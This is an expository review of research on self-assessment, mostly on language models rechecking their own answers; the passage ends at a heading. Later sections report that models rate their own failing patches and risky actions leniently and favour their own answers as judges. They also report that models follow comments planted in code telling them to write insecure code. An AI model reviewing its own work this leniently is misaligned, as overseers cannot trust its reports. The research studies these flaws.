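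Checklists have a mixed record. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a surgical safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and major complications from 11% to 7%. But David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that after 101 Ontario hospitals adopted such checklists, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance. Both studies compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements could have affected the results. Checklists also cover only the errors that someone foresaw when writing them. And surgical teams go through these lists aloud together, so they are only partly a form of self-checking.

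People rate themselves somewhat more accurately when the question is specific. Zell and Krizan found an average correlation of 0.28 between self-ratings and performance when people rated their ability at a particular task, and 0.18 when they rated themselves more broadly. Specific questions don't always help, though. In one study covered by Davis and colleagues, 12 trainee doctors and their supervisors assessed how the trainees had handled a patient with possible dementia. They agreed on six of seven general ratings but on none of the 17 specific items.

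The poor performers in Kruger and Dunning's logic study judged their own tests more accurately after a short lesson in logic, as one would expect if they had lacked the knowledge to see their mistakes. Practice with feedback should also improve self-assessment in other skills, and the high correlation for language suggests that years of it can. A single course may not be enough. By the end of their course, the clinicians who injected the artificial knee were still overconfident, and their confidence matched their skill only slightly better than before.

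## Language models asked to recheck their own answers

A language model asked to check its answer in the next message still has that answer in its input, whereas a radiologist who rereads an old scan has mostly forgotten her first reading. In intrinsic self-correction, the model also gets no outside information. Many researchers in 2023 expected rechecking to help anyway, because recognizing an error seemed easier than avoiding one.

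Two methods from that year became well known. Aman Madaan and colleagues proposed Self-Refine, in which a model answers a question, criticizes its answer, and uses the criticism to write a better one. Noah Shinn and colleagues proposed Reflexion, in which a model attempts a task, receives a signal about whether it succeeded, and writes a note on what went wrong for its next attempt. Both teams reported large improvements.

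Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that rechecking mostly made answers worse. In three successive messages, they asked the model a question, told it to review its answer and find problems, and told it to answer again in light of the review. For a second round, they repeated the last two messages. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly answered 95.5% of 200 sampled grade-school math problems at first, 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the older GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

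In one of the math problems, a man eats two yogurts a day, yogurts cost $5 for four, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When told to "find problems with your answer", it said it had made a mistake and replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The people in Trouche and colleagues' experiments mostly stuck to their bad arguments, whereas these models also gave up good answers.

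The instruction was part of the cause, since it implies that there are problems to find. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, simply to verify whether its answer was correct, its math score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. But none of the wordings they tried raised accuracy.

### Why the early results looked better

The most serious of Huang and colleagues' three criticisms of the earlier work was that some researchers had used the answer key to decide when to stop rechecking. Their software stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so a recheck could never spoil a right answer. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the same common-sense questions where its accuracy otherwise fell sharply. On a multiple-choice question, a model that is repeatedly told it is wrong can find the right answer by elimination.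 The method is also of little practical use, because anyone who has the answer key doesn't need the model.

Huang and colleagues also objected to comparing methods that use unequal amounts of computation. A model that answers, reviews and answers again uses several times as much computation as a model that answers once, so a fair comparison would give the alternative the same amount. A simple alternative is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations and take the most common answer. They compared this voting with a "debate" in which copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticized one another's answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a debate using nine responses and 88.2% for a vote among nine. Voting probably works because wrong answers vary more than right ones, and because no attempt starts from an earlier attempt's mistake.

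Their last criticism concerned weak first prompts. In one test of Self-Refine, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that it had to use all of them. The model then had to identify the missing ones during review. When Huang and colleagues reran these prompts, self-correction raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. Most of this apparent benefit came from making the requirement clear. When they put the word "ALL" in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

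The next year, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found the same flaws in many other papers. They concluded that no major study had shown a model improving its best first answers through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually suited to it. Examples are naming several politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately, and making 24 out of four given numbers, where the arithmetic is easy to check. They identified the model's own feedback as the weak point, and found wide agreement that models revise well with reliable external feedback, such as the results of running code.

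### The arithmetic of rechecking

Whether rechecking raises accuracy depends on three numbers. Let A be the share of questions that the model answers correctly at first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, define two more. The confidence level, CL, is the share of right answers that are still right after the recheck. The critique score, CS, is the share of wrong answers that the recheck fixes. Every answer that is right at the end was either right and stayed right, or wrong and got fixed, so:

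new accuracy = A × CL + (1 − A) × CS

Subtracting A gives the change in accuracy:

change = (1 − A) × CS − A × (1 − CL)

The term before the minus sign is the gain from fixing errors, and the term after it is the loss from regressions, which are right answers that the review made wrong.

If a model gets 95% of questions right, even a recheck that fixes half of its errors adds only 2.5 points to its score. Changing one in every 38 right answers to a wrong one cancels that gain. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls this a base-rate effect. A strong model has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix, so rechecking helps only if it rarely spoils a right answer.

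The break-even point is where gains and losses are equal:

A × (1 − CL) = (1 − A) × CS

Collecting the terms in A gives A × (1 − CL + CS) = CS, and therefore:

A = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

A model whose first accuracy is below this figure gains from a recheck, and a model above it loses.

If the model keeps rechecking, its accuracy approaches the same break-even point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive this by assuming that CL and CS stay the same in every round. Each round then multiplies the distance from the break-even point by CL − CS. If CL is 90% and CS is 40%, the break-even point is 80% and each round halves the distance to it. A model that starts at 60% goes to 70%, then 75%, and never passes 80%. The paper calls the break-even point an upper bound, but this is true only for models that start below it. A model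 that starts at 90% falls to 85% and keeps falling toward 80%.

In five-round tests, the predicted curves fit the real ones well. But the assumption can't be exactly right, because errors that survive a round are probably harder to fix than those already fixed.

The formula also shows how much an answer key distorts the results. If the process uses the key to stop whenever an answer is right, CL is 100% and the ceiling becomes CS / CS, or 100%, so even a model that rarely fixes its errors will eventually get everything right.

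It is hard to raise CL and CS together by changing the prompt. In a 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, recheck its answers by asking it the same question again. Averaged over three tests, it kept 90.9% of its right answers (CL) and fixed 29.3% of its wrong ones (CS). A prompt that encouraged criticism raised CS to 48.7% but cut CL to 67.8%. That lowers the break-even point from about 76% to about 60%, so rechecking with the more critical prompt is useful to fewer models.

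Zhang found something similar when testing 11 models with five different recheck instructions on yes-or-no questions about a short text. All five instructions lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, and the ones that pushed hardest for a change lowered it more. Revising answers to yes-or-no questions is especially risky, because changing a right answer always makes it wrong. A reviewer that flipped answers at random would move any model's accuracy toward 50%.

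### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on several kinds of task. Its results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, show how much the task matters. In one task, a logic puzzle, the model receives a list of conditions, such as "x14 or x19 must be true", and must mark each variable true or false so that every condition holds. One example has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

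Haiku first solved 177 of 234 puzzles, an accuracy of 75.6%. When it rechecked its answers, it kept all 177 correct ones (a CL of 100%) and fixed 42 of the 57 wrong ones (a CS of 73.7%), which raised its accuracy to 93.6%.

Haiku first answered 140 of 400 multiple-choice reasoning questions correctly, or 35.0%. When it rechecked its answers, it fixed 51 wrong ones but spoiled 53 right ones, which left it at 34.5%. It kept only 62.1% of its right answers (CL) and fixed 19.6% of its wrong ones (CS). At those rates, rechecking lowers accuracy when the starting score is above 34.1%, and Haiku started just above that.

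The table compares these results with two from Yang and colleagues on grade-school math. Llama 3 8B started below its break-even point and improved, while the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo started above its own and got worse.

| Model and task | Right at first (A) | Right answers kept (CL) | Wrong answers fixed (CS) | Right after recheck | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 100% | 73.7% | 93.6% | 100% |
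| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple choice | 35.0% | 62.1% | 19.6% | 34.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, math | 71.0% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, math | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 92.1% | 88.2% |

Stav and colleagues also looked for this pattern within a large set of reasoning problems. They had two other language models score 23 types of problem by how easy it is to check an answer. These scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from rechecking, compared with 0.54 for how much reasoning a problem needs. Rechecking lowered performance on movie recommendations, where there is little to check, by 4.3 points. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a set of clues who lives in which house, although the two models had rated these harder to check than most. The correlation also varied by model, from 0.68 for Haiku to 0.13 for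 Gemini 3 Pro.

Two of Huang and colleagues' criticisms apply to this study. It didn't compare rechecking with voting or any other use of the same computing power. And on the multiple-choice questions, the first prompt required a one-letter answer, while the revision prompt allowed step-by-step thinking. Some of the gains may therefore come from letting the model reason at all, which would also explain why problems that need more reasoning gained more. The logic puzzles are stronger evidence that the model was checking its answers. Extra reasoning could explain many of the 42 repairs, but the model also kept all 177 of its correct solutions, and it would probably have lost some of those if it had merely solved every puzzle again.

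Even when answers are easy to check, rechecking doesn't help a model that changes them whether or not they are wrong. In a version of the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should point to three target words and away from three decoys. When asked to recheck its own clue, Haiku replaced it 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report more favorable results in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which introduces CorrectBench, a set of tests covering common sense, mathematics and programming. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised scores on grade-school math from 86.5% to 91.7%, but the models averaged 92.0% when asked to reason step by step without any review. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions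 normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests that something besides a lack of knowledge was wrong with the first answers.

CorrectBench also measured repairs and regressions separately for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of its hardest tests, using a method called Chain-of-Verification. The model writes questions that would test its answer, then answers them. This fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right answers wrong. At those rates, rechecking raises accuracy when the model starts below a break-even point of about 84% correct, as it does on many hard tasks.

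Zhang's study covers the most models, with 29 whose weights are public. Rechecking lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school math, and 9 of 26 on problems about cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most on math, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% even though the recheck turned 19% of its right answers wrong. But in CorrectBench, the same model scored 81.6% on a sample of the same test without any recheck. It seems Zhang's setup produced unusually poor first answers, and the recheck recovered part of the loss.

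Zhang also tried using features of the first answer, such as how confident the model was, to decide whether to recheck it. One model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it rechecked everything, but rose to 86.0% when it rechecked selectively. Another model would have gained 28 points on the cause-and-effect problems by rechecking everything, but gained nothing under the selection rule. These results are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the rule had been tested on fresh questions.

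### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

A model can fail at self-correction by not detecting that an answer is wrong, by locating the error in the wrong step, or by finding the faulty step but being unable to fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately by giving three older models 500 of the harder grade-school math problems and collecting their wrong answers.

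GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its wrong answers as wrong but fixed only 27% when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10% and fixed 29%. A model can evidently fix an error without identifying it, perhaps by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. But the detection figures are hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong answers. A model that called every answer wrong would score 100%, even though it would also reject all its right answers.

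The third model, DeepSeek-Chat, got the most first answers right (94%) but fixed the smallest share of its errors (17%). Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A weak model often makes arithmetic mistakes that it can catch on a second look, while a strong model is more likely to have misunderstood the problem, and will misunderstand it again. If Li is right, the errors that remain as models improve will be the ones that self-review is least able to catch.

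The evidence for this is weak. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and fixed five, and the plausible range for its correction rate overlaps with the other models' ranges. The models themselves also classified their errors as slips or misunderstandings. Stav and colleagues' results are inconclusive too. Their strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, fixed the smallest share of its errors on short-answer reasoning problems, the second-largest share on multiple-choice ones, and all of its errors on the logic puzzles. A deep error may matter less when the answer is easy to check.

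Li also asked the models to locate their errors, then gave them those locations as hints. The hints hurt two of the three models, though Li writes in the abstract that they hurt all three. GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its errors without hints and 16% with them, while Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29% without hints and 13% with them. DeepSeek-Chat fixed five errors without hints and eight with them. If a model misjudged where it went wrong, the hint could easily mislead it further. Gladys Tyen and colleagues had earlier found that models could correct their errors when given the true location, but were poor at finding it themselves.

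Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, made the location easier to find. Their method has the model write its reasoning one complete step at a time, with each step numbered. If a check finds the answer wrong, the model names the first faulty step. The software then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. For this to work, the part that remains must contain no errors. With numbered steps, 60–80% of the attempts left an error-free beginning, compared with 30–45% when the model had to quote the faulty passage from ordinary running text. Starting from an error-free beginning made a successful repair two to four times as likely. (The researchers used three other models to decide where the first error really was, and all three agreed only about half the time.)

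When the software used the answer key to decide which answers needed work, accuracy was 20–40% higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Some of this gain came from having the key at all, but the version with unnumbered text used the same key and gained less. So the models could often find and fix an error once they were told there was one.

Without the key, the method did more harm than good. When the models checked their own answers, they flagged 68% of the wrong ones but also a third of the right ones. They fixed 6.2% of the wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of the right ones. At those rates, the method would help only a model that was right less than about 36% of the time. Samanta and colleagues then sampled nine verdicts on each answer and started a repair only if all nine were "wrong". This cut the share of right answers spoiled to 6.0%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers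 fixed to 3.5%, so the 36% threshold barely changed.

A simple safeguard worked better. The software restored the original answer if the model flagged it but could find no faulty step, or if the model ran out of attempts. Revisions had spoiled 51% of initially correct answers in the first situation and 77% in the second. With the safeguard, the method fixed more answers than it spoiled and beat Self-Refine for all but one of the eight models. Samanta and colleagues say it is still unclear whether this is real self-correction or just a well-organized way of trying again.

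At the detection rates Samanta and colleagues measured, a model's approval of its own answer makes the answer more likely to be right but does not guarantee it. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, and people use only the answers it approves on review. About 11% of the approved answers would be wrong, compared with 20% before the review, but the review would also have rejected a third of the right answers.

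### Models that recheck while they answer

When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4, it produced its first answer in a single pass through the problem. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long working before answering. The working often includes remarks such as "Wait, that's a problem" and second attempts at the same calculation. A reasoning model's first accuracy, A, therefore already includes the effect of some self-review, and asking the model to check its answer adds another review.

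In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning models' built-in rechecks contribute. They collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight models and marked every point where a solution reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the rechecks after the first possible answer left it unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first possible answer made up 17–48% of the total and added 1.4–3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

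These figures may understate how useful rechecking is. The 2% is a share of all rechecks, including those where the answer was already right and should have been left alone, so it is a poor measure of how often the models fix an error when there is one. Kang and colleagues also counted only corrections made after a complete answer. If a model fixed a bad step partway through, that counted as part of its first try.

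*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking them afterward, and all five corrections concerned the format. The researchers then took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or another reasoning model had failed to correct itself, cut off the working after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to explain why it had failed and change its strategy. This helped in some cases, but the researchers had chosen cases they knew to be wrong, so the prompt included information the model would not normally have, namely that its answer was wrong.

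Rechecks seem to do more good in training. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on worked solutions with different numbers of rechecks, keeping the total amount of text the same. Solutions with six possible answers produced models about 4 points more accurate than solutions with only one. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better rechecking. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer solutions show the model several routes to the same result. (These models learned by imitation. Rewarding a model directly for judging its work accurately, as the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 did with proofs, is a different kind of training.)

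An extra review usually does little to improve a reasoning model's answer. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 80.9% to 82.3% on short-answer reasoning and from 84.0% to 85.1% on multiple choice. Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, and the review added considerable time. In Zhang's study, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 math answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. About half of its first attempts had reached a length limit before it finished its working, so the extra computing might have been better used to let it finish.

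## The same error shown to a model as its own or as someone else's

When a model leaves an error in its own answer, it may be unable to recognize the error, or it may have the knowledge to do so but not use it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by showing the model the same error twice, once as its own work and once as someone else's. If it corrects the error only when told the work is someone else's, lack of knowledge can't be the reason. The psychologists who presented people's own arguments to them as a stranger's relied on the same idea, but people could remember the original and notice the switch, which a model in a new session can't do.

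### An error in the model's own turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors in either the user's turn or the model's. (The figures below come from a later revision of the paper.) In the simplest case, a question asking what 1 + 1 equals is followed by "The answer is 3." When both the question and the wrong answer were in the user's turn, the model replied that the answer was 2. When the wrong answer was in the model's own turn and the model could continue from there, it ended the turn without correcting the error.

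The test contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school math solutions into which another model had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder math solutions with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui counted how often a model still reached the right final answer, and defined the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

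A blind spot of 0% means that a model corrects errors in its own turn as well as it corrects errors in the user's turn, and 100% means that it never corrects errors in its own turn. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when the error was in its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 42.7/99.7, or about 57%.

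The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 non-reasoning models with public weights. Roughly, for every 100 errors that such a model corrected in the user's turn, it corrected only 35 or 36 in its own.

But the two conditions differ in more than the apparent author. When the false statement is in the user's turn, the model has to reply, and correcting the statement is an obvious way to do so. When it is in the model's own turn, the model has just finished answering, nobody has asked it to check, and it would usually stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears, and so makes claims only about the conversational role.

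Much of the blind spot seems to come from a failure to start checking. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. On the school math problems, the models recovered from 18.3% of errors in their own turn without "Wait" and 79.6% with it, compared with 88.1% when the error was in the user's turn. But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, and every item in the test contains an error, so the test can't measure how often the word would lead models to change right answers to wrong ones. Such changes made many of the rechecks in earlier experiments harmful.

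### Errors the models really made

The researcher took almost all of these errors from elsewhere and presented them as the model's own. Tsui also ran the test on natural errors, with much less impressive results. When three small, older models (Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) saw wrong answers they had produced and left uncorrected, now placed in the user's turn, they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the question set.

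The blind-spot formula isn't useful here. The set contains only errors that the model had failed to correct, so its accuracy in its own turn is zero by definition and the formula would always give 100%. The test instead measures how many of these missed errors a model catches when they seem to be someone else's, which is about one in ten at best.

Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the mistakes planted in school math when they were in the user's turn, but from only 9.9% of its own mistakes in another collection of math problems. That collection includes harder olympiad questions, but leaving out the hardest sources raises the figure only to 12.4%. The likely reason for the gap is that Llama's own mistakes are all on questions it got wrong, while another model's planted mistake can be on a question Llama finds easy.

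Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum, the share of errors that the models demonstrably had the knowledge to catch. Even this may be slightly too high, since a second attempt at a hard question sometimes succeeds by luck. For the other 90% or so, the models may have lacked the knowledge to fix the error, in which case changing the apparent author would not help, or the error may have misled them even when it appeared in the user's turn. Stronger models might do better, but these three seem to miss most errors because of blind spots that persist whoever appears to have written the answer, rather than because of leniency toward their own work.

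### Naming an error and getting the answer right

A model can also work around an error without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any errors. In some runs they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, as output from a tool such as a calculator, or as an entry in a system-supplied memory file.

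In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these outside roles clearly made the model more likely to name and reject the claim, with the best role adding between 23 and 93 percentage points. In a set of ordering puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the false claim when it appeared only in the model's own working, but flagged it 93.3% of the time when it also came from the user. The samples were small, about 30 problems per combination, and the researchers kept only problems on which the model had let the error pass when nobody asked for an audit.

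Final answers hardly improved. The models had often recalculated and reached the right answer anyway, without mentioning the false step. That omission matters little to someone who uses only the answer, but much more when a person or another program relies on the review to find errors, because the false claim stays in the record and someone may reuse it.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the models flagged the claim more often simply because they saw it twice. Repeating it inside the model's own working raised the flagging rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart accounted for some of the increase. Qwen2.5 72B flagged 16.7% of false claims in math problems with no repetition, 40.0% when a pair of tags with no stated role surrounded the repeated claim, and 70.0% when the claim appeared as a memory entry. So a little under half of the increase did not depend on whose claim it seemed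 to be.

### Why the role might matter

Tsui attributes the difference mainly to training data. Developers teach a model to hold conversations by training it on example answers, and people who write or select examples prefer polished ones. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". The typical example contained none in five ordinary training sets, but in two large sets written by reasoning models it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. The ordinary sets include many corrections of other people's mistakes, but few answers that begin wrongly and then recover.

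Tsui tested this explanation by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets. The blind spot fell by 76%. On school math, the model recovered from 36.3% of errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about math, so the model had probably picked up a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical knowledge. A small part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's turn, where its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Reasoning models have little or no blind spot on this test, as the explanation predicts.

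Tsui also studied activations, the long lists of numbers a network produces as it processes text, in two small models. Tsui averaged the difference between the activations for errors in the model's turn and those for the same errors in the user's turn, then subtracted a multiple of that average while the model was processing an error of its own. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's recovery rate on school math from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, whereas shifting the activations by the same amount in a random direction raised it to no more than 2.8%. So the model's internal record of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, however, so it must work in some other way.

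Chen and colleagues propose that models lack "addressability", meaning that they have not learned to treat a sentence in their own working as a separate claim they can reject. The result with the tags fits this idea, because the tags made the claim easier to single out without attributing it to someone else. The failure of general warnings also fits. Telling Qwen2.5 72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered its flagging rate from 16.7% to 3.3%. But the researchers could not predict from the model's activations which errors it would flag, and they regard the internal mechanism as unresolved.

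These explanations all describe habits that training could produce even in a model that doesn't want a favorable verdict.

### Models rating their own code and actions

Tsui measured whether models corrected errors without being asked, which differs somewhat from reviewing. Khullar and colleagues asked ten models to rate code patches and actions such as forwarding an email. The model rated the work in the same turn it produced it, in its next turn, or in a new session where the work appeared in the user's turn.

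They compared the patch ratings with test results using a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that the reviewer rated a randomly chosen patch that passed its tests higher than a randomly chosen patch that failed, counting a tie as half. A reviewer who guesses scores 0.5, and one who always rates passing patches above failing ones scores 1.

The reviewer scored 0.99 in a new session, 0.92 when it rated the patch in its next turn, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same turn. It therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the new session, and 11 in 100 in the same turn. The near-perfect score in the new session also means that the model was able to tell these good and bad patches apart, unlike the small models faced with their own math errors.

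Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. If they had all risen by one point, AUROC would not have changed, and a programmer could have compensated by requiring a higher rating. In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to write something insecure, and kept the patches in which it complied. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but 0 when the leak was its own action.

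When Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its own code, more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Tsui found almost no blind spot in reasoning models, possibly because the task was different. Training on worked corrections teaches a model to recover partway through an answer, but it may not make the model stricter about finished work.

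The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the work. When researchers put another model's patch in the reviewer's own turn, the ratings often barely changed. A poorly worded prompt therefore can't explain the effect, since it would have inflated the ratings of every model's patches. But in researcher-written scenarios about scams and suspicious pop-ups, models rated an action as less risky when it appeared in their own turn, even though they hadn't chosen it. When shown essays they hadn't written, seven of the ten models were harsher on average if the essay seemed to be their own.

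### Saying in words who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether naming the author changed the ratings. They left insecure patches in the user's turn and told the model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Each model's average ratings across the three conditions usually stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. Moving the patch into the model's own turn made a much larger difference.

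Five months later, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labels alone did shift verdicts. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences that the researchers supplied, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen a set. The models then scored sets for qualities like originality and coherence on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers labeled each set "your own selection" in some runs and the work of "another language model" in others, regardless of which model had chosen it.

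The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and who actually wrote the set made no detectable difference. The effect went in the same direction for all ten models. Compared with their scores for unlabeled sets, six models gave higher scores to sets labeled "own" and lower scores to sets labeled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" sets, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" sets. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered "other" sets more.

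The two effects are similar in size. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues called the effect of words weak because they were comparing it with the effect of the model's own turn. Chae and colleagues had no such comparison, and their 4,800 evaluations on sets of matched quality could detect a small but consistent shift.

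The tasks also differ in how much a reviewer can check. An insecure patch contains a flaw that the reviewer can find, whereas nobody can prove that a set of story ingredients deserves a 4 for originality. A label may influence the reviewer more when there is less to check. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.20. It also lowered scores for feasibility, so the label doesn't simply make models more lenient. Neither experiment can show which label produced more accurate scores, because neither had right answers to compare them with.

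*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) used questions with right answers. Averaged over 40 versions of various models, an answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when labeled as the model's own than when labeled as another model's. The label had no consistent effect on whether models corrected wrong answers. In one comparison, every model corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so no difference could appear. On a harder set of public questions, models left some errors uncorrected, but the label still made little difference to final accuracy. A small shift in ratings could still matter to someone choosing between two closely rated answers or approving everything above a fixed score.

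Wording had a larger effect when a model had to choose between two answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument against an answer they had just given correctly. The models abandoned the right answer 48.7% of the time when the argument was anonymous and 55.7% when a note said they had written it in an earlier session. The increase ranged from half a percentage point to 18.7 percentage points. The study did not test attributing the argument to another model, so some of the increase may come from naming any author at all.

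Seeing its own earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a small Google model for the latitudes of cities and then let it reconsider, usually after telling it what another model had supposedly answered. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it. But the model gave more weight to advice that contradicted its answer than to advice that agreed.

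Saraf, Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* that the label "Claude" raised the scores of blog posts and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of the content. If Claude scores a post higher because it is labeled "Claude", it may be favoring itself or responding to Claude's reputation. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by not naming any models.

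### Testing a reviewer on other people's work

A company that wants a coding model to approve its own patches in the same conversation can overestimate the model's accuracy if it tests the model only on patches by other people or models, checking its ratings against the patches' test results. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer scored 0.99 on another model's patches, even when those patches appeared in the reviewer's own turn. That score means the reviewer would rate a bad patch above a good one in about 1 pair in 100, but with its own patches the number could be as high as 11. The company might also set its approval threshold too low, because the test would not measure how much the model inflates its ratings of its own failing patches.

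(The paper's text and one of its captions disagree about whether the reviewer of its own patches here was Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. If the caption is right, the comparison between own and outside patches involves two different reviewers. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is unaffected, and a comparison of many pairs of models also found the most inflation where reviewer and author were the same.)

Planted errors can also lead the company to overestimate the benefit of moving the review to the user's turn. Its model may correct most planted errors there, but Tsui's results for natural errors suggest that the move may help much less with the mistakes the model actually makes.

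A fair experiment would have the model write the patches itself and review them at the same point in the conversation as in real use, with test results to show which patches work. Even that experiment would cover only short exchanges, like those Khullar and colleagues studied, and not the long sessions in which coding agents now do much of their work.

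## Language models grading their own answers against other models' answers

Developers often have a language model compare several models' answers, possibly including its own. The grader can choose the better of two answers, score each one, or check each answer against a rubric, a list of requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't. Grading this way is cheaper than hiring people. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human graders would have cost at least $5,000.

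The scores are less useful if the grader shows self-preference, rating its own outputs above other models' outputs of equal quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written rubrics. After correction for GPT-5's general leniency, its scores for its own answers were about 4 points out of 100 higher than those of a five-model panel. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the gap was nearly 11 points. A few points can decide which of the leading models ranks first. When the scores serve as rewards in training, a model whose grader shares its biases could learn to score higher without getting better at the task.

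### Separating bias from quality

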